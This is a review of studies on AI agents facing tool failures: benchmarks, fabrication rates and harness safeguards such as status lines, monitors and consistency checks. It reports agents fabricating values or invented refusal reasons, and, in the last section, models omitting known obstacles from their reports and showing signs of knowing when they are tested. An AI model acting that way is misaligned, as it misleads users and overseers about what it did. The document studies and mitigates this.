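*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026) tests models on 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a bank account is. The model has to call a tool to find the answer, but the tool always fails, and retrying returns the same response. Since the model can't get the value any other way, the honest answer is that the tool did not supply it.

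The benchmark has eight kinds of failure. The tool reports an error in two, and in the other six it reports success but returns nothing usable. An answer counts as dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or refuses for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy. The main results cover the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose, 86 for each kind of failure. The table shows these results for a prompt typical of deployed agents, which instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns.

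| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A "redacted" placeholder | Success | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | Success | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

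The count includes both invented balances and replies that give the garbled text as the balance. The second kind is less likely to mislead a user, because most readers would recognise it as broken.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also ran some of their prompts on three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All four models date from 2025 and were more than a year old when the study appeared, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

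### A line for admitting failure

Overall, 14.10% of answers under this prompt were dishonest. The researchers then added an instruction to begin every answer with a status line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to use `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This cut the number of dishonest answers from 97 to 6, a rate of 0.87%.

Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a way to declare failure, was less effective. When this instruction was added to the prompt, 6.54% of answers were still dishonest, and when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, 4.51% were. The researchers concluded that the model needs a named alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined specified what to do when a tool fails. Under the prompt of one of them, CrewAI, the status line was less effective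 but still cut dishonest answers from 28.3% to 6.1%.

The harness can read the status line as well. When the model declared a failure, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. Almost half of the answers without the line contained fabrications, so a harness could hold back any answer that lacks it for checking.

The benchmark contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the model would report a failure when the tool had worked. The researchers also tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The line can help only if the model detects the error. A garbled balance is obviously unusable, but 160,884 is a plausible number of vice-presidents, and a model that received it would probably write `OK`.

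### Partial data and outright denials

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer tasks that agents could often complete despite a fault. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones over 2,100 runs. They tested two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4.

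Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs in which a tool returned partial data, a higher rate than for any other fault. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%.

This result is compatible with the previous benchmark, where cut-off responses caused few dishonest answers, because the gap was obvious there. The cut removed the value the user had asked for, whereas here the remaining rows were enough to compute a total and nothing showed that others were missing.

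To test whether the content of the response was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways:

| Response to the same call | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When agents were explicitly told that a request had been denied, the share that failed and said so hardly changed. More agents found another way to the correct answer, so the clear notice improved their work as well as their reporting.

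Instructing agents to be honest helped much less when they had no notice that something had gone wrong. The instruction cut the fabrication rate from about 15% to 6% when agents were denied access to a file, but the rate went from 38% to 40% when they received partial data. Agents also seldom checked for themselves. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the affected call at most once.

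The researchers then added a monitor, a stronger model that reviewed the agent's steps after an error and could suggest corrections. They also added code that compared the agent's figures with the tool outputs before it submitted an answer. Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In these runs, there was usually no error to trigger the monitor. The code check also found no mismatch when the agent computed a total from half the rows, because the total agreed with the rows it had received.

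The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model, explaining about 6% of the variation in fabrication compared with about 4%, but neither predicts well whether a given run will contain fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all its runs, but in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

### Warnings that agents disregard

To warn an agent about a fault that leaves no trace in the response, a harness must first detect the fault. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which sends extra queries and checks whether the results are consistent. Suppose the people search from the last section could also count vice-presidents at companies outside a size range. If the filter works, the 28,417 inside the range and the 132,467 outside it add up to 160,884, the total for all companies. If the service ignores the size range, both searches return 160,884 and the sum is twice the total.

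The researchers ran this kind of check on their catalogue of records and compared several ways of acting on the result. The table shows the percentage of silent-fault runs in which the agent reported a wrong count.

| What the harness did | Seven open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
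| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withheld the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

For most models, a warning by itself changed little. The open-weight models did respond to it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grading counted a wrong number as wrong even if it came with a caveat, so the table somewhat overstates how many users would have been misled, though someone who needs the number for a budget may well use it anyway.

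Warnings were much more effective when the prompt also allowed models to answer "cannot be determined", as they were with the status line in the earlier benchmark. The effect varied between models, and the open-weight models got between 0% and 59% of answers wrong. When the prompt allowed that answer but gave no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

Warnings also lowered the GPT-5.6 models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks, from 92% with no check to 72% with warnings.

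A second model can also review each response, but the response has to contain a clue. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that looks for messages such as "Service under maintenance" in responses with a success code. It nearly doubled one of the two measures of success on a set of database tasks. The faults that Dip and colleagues studied left no such message. A reviewer that saw only the response left about 71% of answers wrong, even when the harness blocked every result the reviewer rejected. With the same blocking and access to the extra queries, it left 6.1% wrong.

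### Letting the harness decide

In SilentGuard, the harness makes the final decision rather than the agent. It passes on any result that satisfies its checks. If a result fails, the harness sends the same call again. If the new result also fails, the harness either withholds it or issues a warning, depending on how reliable the check is. It withholds a count that doesn't add up, because the error shows that the service did not answer the request correctly. It only issues a warning when the check comes from a pattern in past responses, such as a field that has always been positive, because these checks can be wrong.

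For questions about counts, the harness also rejects any final answer that contains an unchecked number. After two rejections, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

Hiding the failed count was important. In another version, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. In that version, 8.8% of the open-weight models' answers were wrong, as were 31% to 36% of the GPT-5.6 models' answers. The open-weight models often kept sending different queries until one passed the check, even though it answered a different question.

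SilentGuard did not reduce the open-weight models' accuracy on fault-free tasks, which stayed at 84.9%. Its main cost is that it rarely helps an agent find the right number. When there was a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined". The researchers estimated what this would mean if a quarter of tasks had a fault:

| | Tasks answered | Answers that are wrong |
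|---|---|---|
| Without SilentGuard | 90% | 24.6% |
| With SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how harmful a wrong number is compared with no number.

The system also misses faults that keep the counts consistent. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the design, it cut wrong results from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also cut correct results from 38.9% to 19.0%.

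In another test, the harness repaired failed counts by computing them another way. On the new faults, this produced 79 correct counts, up from SilentGuard's 41, but also 102 wrong ones, up from 53. The harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Telling the agent its budget

Limits on tool calls or tokens are easier to report because the harness has them before the agent starts. It can display the limit at the start and then what remains after every step.

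Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. They limited the agents' tool calls instead of tokens, partly because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. After each tool response, a component called Budget Tracker added the number of calls used and remaining to the transcript.

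The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, although some of these gains were within the variation between runs. The tracker also saved money, as these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set show:

| Limit for each tool | Budget shown | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
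|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With a limit of 100 calls, the agent without the tracker made only about 14 searches on average. It usually stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. At that limit, the tracker helped mainly by showing the agent how many calls it had left. This is almost the opposite of clipping, because the agent was asking for less than it could get.

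Besides reporting the budget, the tracker began with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each update included a reminder to make the best use of what was left. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of knowing the budget.

### The flag, the executed request and the rule

The people search ignored the size range. It could have reported this in several ways, and each would have let the agent correct something different.

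| Form of notice | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Part of the request was not applied | Withhold the total, add a caveat or try another request |
| Executed request | Searched for vice-presidents at companies of any size | Describe the 160,884 people correctly and identify the missing filter |
| Rule | Separate the two ends of a size range with a comma | Send a corrected request and get 28,417 |

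An agent that gets only a flag knows not to trust the total but has to guess how to get a better one. This helps explain why SilentGuard's agents so rarely recovered, although in many of those tests the service would have given a wrong count no matter how the agent phrased its request.

Returning the executed request to the agent would correct its record of what the tool did, just as returning the executed action corrects a controller's estimate of its machine. The agent could then accurately report the total as the number of vice-presidents at companies of any size. But it still wouldn't know why the service had dropped the filter. None of the experiments in this section returned the executed request to the agent, so how much this would help a language model is untested here.

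There is better evidence for enforcing the rule. For the public services whose documentation misnamed a filter, Dip and colleagues also had the harness check each request's parameter names against the service's published list and reject requests with unknown names before they ran. Correct answers from the open-weight models rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, and wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.0%. This check alone did as well as all of SilentGuard. Unlike the agents whose counts the harness withheld, these agents could recover, because the service had a working filter.

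The check covered only what the published list contained, so when the documentation gave the right name for a date filter but the wrong format for its value, every answer was still wrong. Someone also has to keep a rule up to date for it to be useful, as the misnamed filter shows.

A rejection can also include a suggested correction. Wright and colleagues describe a component that checks each call before it runs and returns the problem, the evidence and a proposed fix. They tested it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on simulated airline bookings. The success rate rose only from 47.0% to 48.5%. On a stricter measure, which requires success in all four attempts, it rose from 26.0% to 30.0%. Some of the checks rely on another language model's judgement, so the suggested fix may be wrong.

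A harness can combine these forms, as industrial controllers do when they send both a value and a limit status. For the people search, it could flag the dropped filter, show the query that ran and give the accepted format.

### From the agent to the user

Even an agent that knows what went wrong may not tell the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

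According to the card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". They already knew about these obstacles, so a clearer error from the tool would not necessarily have helped. On most other alignment tests, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz is less reassured by this than the summary might suggest, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

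OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This fits the earlier finding that an honesty instruction helps agents that have received an explicit error. But even with an instruction, the user still relies on the model's account of what happened. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, some answers had a correct `FAILED` line followed by a false explanation of the failure. A harness could show the user the original error next to the agent's answer, so that the user would learn about a missing file even if the agent didn't mention it.
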